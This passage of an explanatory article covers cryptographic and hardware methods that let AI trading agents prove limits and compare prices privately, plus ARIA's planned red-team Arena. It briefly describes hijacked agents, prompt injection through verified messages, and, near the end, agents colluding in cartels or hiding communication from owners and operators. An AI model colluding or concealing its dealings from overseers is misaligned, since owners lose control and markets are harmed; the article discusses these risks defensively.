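The result is a commitment to the amount left over. Ana's agent then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that this hidden amount lies between 0 and 2³² − 1. The proof convinces the supplier that this is true without revealing anything else. If the order were over the limit, the amount would be negative and the agent couldn't produce a valid proof.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) presents a working system for the reverse case, where the limit is known and the order is secret. A trading agent proves that a client's order is under the limit without revealing the order's size. On one ordinary cloud processor, creating a 32-bit proof took 6.2 milliseconds and checking it took 1.0 millisecond, both negligible beside the time a language model takes to write a reply. The proof was 608 bytes long.

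An attacker who hijacks the agent can make it say that the order is under the cap, but can't make it produce a valid proof if the order is over. Each proof works for only one request, so nobody can reuse it for a different order. The system withstood all eleven types of attack that Gopalakrishna tried, and it works over both MCP and A2A, although neither protocol has a standard place for a proof. Gopalakrishna designed it mainly for agents within one organisation. The mathematics would be the same between two companies, but they would first have to agree on who decides what needs proving. If agents could set their own conditions, a compromised one could choose a cap so high any order would pass.

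The proof also applies only to the number in the commitment, which may not match the company's records. In the chair example, the company's signature on the commitment to *L* addresses this problem. Without it, the agent could commit to a limit of a million euros and prove, correctly, that €4,000 is less than a million. Gopalakrishna offers a more general solution, which ties each proof to evidence from secure hardware that a particular program read the number from its source. Tests of this part have so far used only a mock authority in place of real hardware.

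### Computing with secrets from both sides

The supplier already knows the order's price, so the spending limit is the only secret in that check. When Ana and the supplier compare their price limits, each must keep their own limit secret from the other. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined inputs without revealing those inputs to one another.

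The simplest example is addition. Suppose three companies want to place a joint order without revealing how many chairs each needs. One company needs 50, so it picks three random-looking numbers, called shares, that add up to 50 if the count restarts at zero after 999, such as 731, 204 and 115. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other companies, which do the same with their own orders. Each company then adds up the three shares it holds and announces the result. The three results add up in the same way to the joint order, and a single share reveals nothing about the 50.

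However, two of the companies could tell each other their orders and subtract both from the total. No cryptography can prevent this, because the information is in the total that everyone agreed to reveal.

Comparing two hidden prices takes more steps than adding them, because the parties have to work through the digits and exchange messages as they go. Larger calculations take more work, so a price comparison is far more practical than a negotiation between two language models. ARIA considers these techniques not yet practical for many purposes, though companies such as Google and TikTok have adopted some of them.

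A trusted execution environment avoids most of this work. This part of a computer shields a running program from the machine's owner. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. Ana's agent and the supplier's agent can each use it to check that the agreed comparison program is running before they send their prices. The program then compares the prices in the ordinary way and returns only the answer.

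According to ARIA, secure hardware is practical today but offers weaker guarantees than cryptography. It suggests using hardware when little money is at stake or other defences are also in place, and cryptography for high-stakes transactions that are simple enough or can tolerate the delay. An order for 50 chairs seems to suit hardware, though the price comparison is also simple enough for cryptography.

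### A private price test and its limits

Suppose Ana's maximum is *b* and the supplier's minimum is *s*, both in whole cents from €0.00 to €163.83, which gives 16,384 possible values. The test returns

*f*(*b*, *s*) = yes if *b* ≥ *s*, otherwise no

If Ana's maximum is €100 and the supplier's minimum is €80, both sides learn that a deal is possible. Ana can then tell that the supplier's minimum is at most €100, but not what it is. The result is only a yes or a no, so it can't carry a prompt injection.

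Now suppose Ana's agent may repeat the test with new prices while the supplier's minimum stays the same. As in the earlier bargaining example, each well-chosen question halves the remaining range, so after *k* tests the number of possible values left is

16,384 / 2^*k* = 2^(14 − *k*)

After 14 tests, only one value is left. Each test was private, but together they have revealed the whole secret. The supplier's agent could find Ana's maximum the same way.

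The protocol therefore has to limit the number of tests. Three tests would still leave 2,048 values, a range of about €20. A stricter rule would allow one test per order, with both sides committing to their prices beforehand. The limit has to apply to the company and not to each agent, or a buyer could return under a new name. The limit should probably also cover similar orders, because a supplier's minimum for the same chair may hardly change from month to month.

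Another option is to make a yes binding. A buyer that entered a high price just to get information might then have to pay it. The buyer could still start low and raise its offer a little at a time, but each no would rule out only the prices up to that offer, so the search would take many more tests.

For a yes to be binding, the protocol must also set a price. If it splits the difference between Ana's maximum of €100 and the supplier's minimum of €80, Ana pays €90 and can work out that the supplier's minimum was 2 × 90 − 100 = €80. Both sides have a reason to misstate their limits. Ana would pay only €85 if she entered €90, and the supplier would earn more if it entered a higher minimum. If she enters €85 and the supplier enters €95, the cryptography works correctly on those false figures and the test returns no, even though both would have gained from a deal.

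### Negotiating inside secure hardware

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies an inventor who wants to sell an idea. The investor won't pay without knowing what the idea is, but once the inventor explains it, the investor may be able to use it without paying. The inventor may therefore say too little for the sale to go ahead.

In one proposal, both sides send agents to negotiate in a trusted execution environment. If the agents agree, the hardware releases only the agreement. If they don't, it deletes the whole conversation. Because the agents, unlike human negotiators, can be made to forget what they heard, an inventor's agent can safely explain everything. In the proposal's economic model, this works even if the agents make some mistakes, partly because of limits on what an agent may spend and which offers it may accept.

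For Ana, this would prevent the supplier from keeping a record of her maximum price after a failed negotiation. But if her agent revealed the figure during the talks, the supplier's agent could still push the price up to it before the deletion.

Agents also have to recognise when they are in such an environment, and a language model's only evidence of this is what its context contains. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to play the inventor's agent and varied the evidence about the hardware. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The table gives averages over 2,000 runs.

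| Evidence the agent received | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Statement that it is not in secure hardware | 0.303 |
| Statement that it is in secure hardware | 0.445 |
| The same statement, and a check that passes | 0.468 |
| The same statement, and a check that fails | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed. A successful check made little difference on average because the models reacted in opposite ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can recognise signs of danger but can't reliably verify safety.

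They also call the models partly gullible, because an unsupported statement raised disclosure by nearly half. That seems a little harsh, since the statement was in the system prompt, which an agent normally has good reason to trust. The experiment doesn't show that the models would believe the same claim from a counterparty. It also used no real secure hardware and relied on the assumption that an agent discloses more when it feels safer.

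A company could avoid the problem by having ordinary software check the attestation and connect the agent only if the attestation is valid. The agent then wouldn't have to judge the evidence, though it might still be too cautious to benefit. In an earlier experiment with the board game Diplomacy, agents that could negotiate under these guarantees formed fewer and weaker alliances than agents that couldn't.

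### Formal languages for agreements

Before two agents can check a protocol, they need an exact description of it. One approach is a choreography, a single program that describes what every participant does. Software translates it into a separate program for each participant and guarantees that none gets stuck, for example with Ana's agent waiting for an invoice while the supplier's agent waits for payment. *Provable Coordination For LLM Agents Via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for groups of language model agents. Its method fixes who sends what to whom but leaves the models' output unpredictable. The conversation will finish even if what the agents say is wrong.

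A choreography also doesn't explain why a self-interested agent would follow it. Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026), in *Pact*, extend choreographies with ideas from game theory. They work at the Basis Research Institute in New York, and their example is the sale of a book:

1. The protocol treats the book's quality as a fact that neither side controls.
2. The buyer declares that it cares about quality, without saying how much.
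3. The buyer sends the title, and the seller chooses a price.
4. The buyer accepts or refuses. If it accepts, the book and the money change hands.

Pact leaves open how the seller calculates the price and when the buyer accepts, both of which an ordinary choreography would fix. Leaving these as choices turns the protocol into a formal game. An agent can add its own beliefs about the other side and calculate whether joining is worthwhile. The declaration in the second step matters because a buyer that doesn't say what it values encourages others to propose protocols in which it pays and gets nothing.

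Gopinathan and colleagues also built a program that works out how each side should play by having it model the other's reasoning. A naive buyer takes a high price as a sign of quality, so the seller charges a high price for any book. A buyer that anticipates this trusts the price less. This reproduces part of the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Ana's agent could use such an analysis to see that an unknown supplier's high price is weak evidence that its chairs are good, but it would still not know how good they are.

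Pact's developers have a preliminary version in Python, but they have not yet formally defined the language's meaning or proved that it translates protocols into games correctly. Until they do, agents that rely on its analysis have to trust the software.

An agreement also needs enforcement. In ARIA's interview *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Samuele Marro describes how his team had language model agents negotiate contracts and turn them into smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out the terms automatically. Marro says nobody can undermine this kind of enforcement, but he gives no figures on how often the agents succeeded.

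A smart contract could stop the supplier from charging €120 for a chair it quoted at €80, because the contract would hold Ana's payment and release exactly €80 per chair. But it can't check the delivery itself. A person or device has to report that the right chairs have reached her warehouse, and that report could be wrong or dishonest. The contract would also enforce any mistake the agents had made in writing it.

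*PACT* (Sharma, 2026), a draft standard unrelated to Basis's language, relies on compensation instead. Both parties sign a contract that states who is liable if the work isn't done, and the liability extends to subcontractors. This approach is closer to ordinary commercial law and might suit a purchase of physical goods better than automatic enforcement, as long as the liable party can pay.

### ARIA's Arena

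Researchers have so far tested these pieces mostly one at a time, often with ARIA funding. ARIA paid for Bottazzi and Park's experiment and Marro's project, and lists Gopinathan's project among the 14 short ones it funded between December 2025 and February 2026. The Scaling Trust Arena is meant to test complete agents against opponents trying to defeat them.

According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* web page, the Arena will be a physical space in the UK where agents run small organisations that trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful organisations, while others, known as red teams, will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs, one of the three companies building the Arena, installed a vending machine run by an AI agent at Anthropic's office.

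ARIA has published an initial specification for the Arena. It planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), each agent gets a task and a set of security policies, such as not leaking certain data, and ARIA scores it on both. This should prevent an agent from winning by refusing to deal with anyone. The £49.8 million programme has an initial prize pool of £8 million, with £250,000 set aside each quarter and a grand prize of £1 million each season.

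The Arena could provide much better evidence than today's simulations, because the teams will have different owners and a financial reason to attack one another. But a good score will show only that an agent withstood the attacks that red teams tried, under policies the organisers wrote for it. In practice, agents will have to work out the policy from users like Ana, who may not know exactly what they want to keep secret.

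### False inputs, harmful messages and bad deals

These methods protect a calculation and its record but, like signatures, they can't show that the inputs are true. Part of ARIA's programme aims to find physical evidence that agents could check, such as proof that a sensor reading is authentic or that a factory made something the way it claims. Some of this research is well established, but ARIA describes other parts as almost non-existent.

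A verified message, like a signed one, can still carry a prompt injection, and privacy may make the attack harder to notice. If the hardware deletes the conversation after a failed deal, Ana's company can't examine how the supplier's agent tried to manipulate its own agent.

A valid protocol also doesn't guarantee a good deal. Ana's agent could buy chairs that don't fit under her desks and still prove that it stayed within its limit, kept her maximum secret and paid the agreed price. A private price test reduces what each side has to disclose, but her agent still has to let the supplier's claims influence what it buys.

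ARIA warns that teaching agents cryptography may also allow misaligned agents or malicious users to collude and form cartels. Cartels are normally fragile because each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others. But if all the sellers put deposits into a smart contract that confiscated them for any price cut, they would have little reason to cheat. Private computation could hide this arrangement from the marketplace's operator, who would still see the prices but might struggle to prove that the sellers had agreed on them.

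ARIA lists hidden communication, alongside binding commitments, among the new abilities that agents could bring to secure dealings. Hidden communication can be useful or dangerous, depending on who the agents are hiding it from. Two companies may want their agents to hide a negotiation from competitors, but neither would want the agents to hide it from their owners.

ARIA also says that AI security still lacks basic definitions of concepts such as intelligence, alignment and robust communication, and compares it to computer security before modern cryptography. Cryptographers can prove that a commitment hides a price because they have defined exactly what hiding means. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a message that informs an agent without manipulating it, so designers can't yet prove that a protocol's messages are safe to read.
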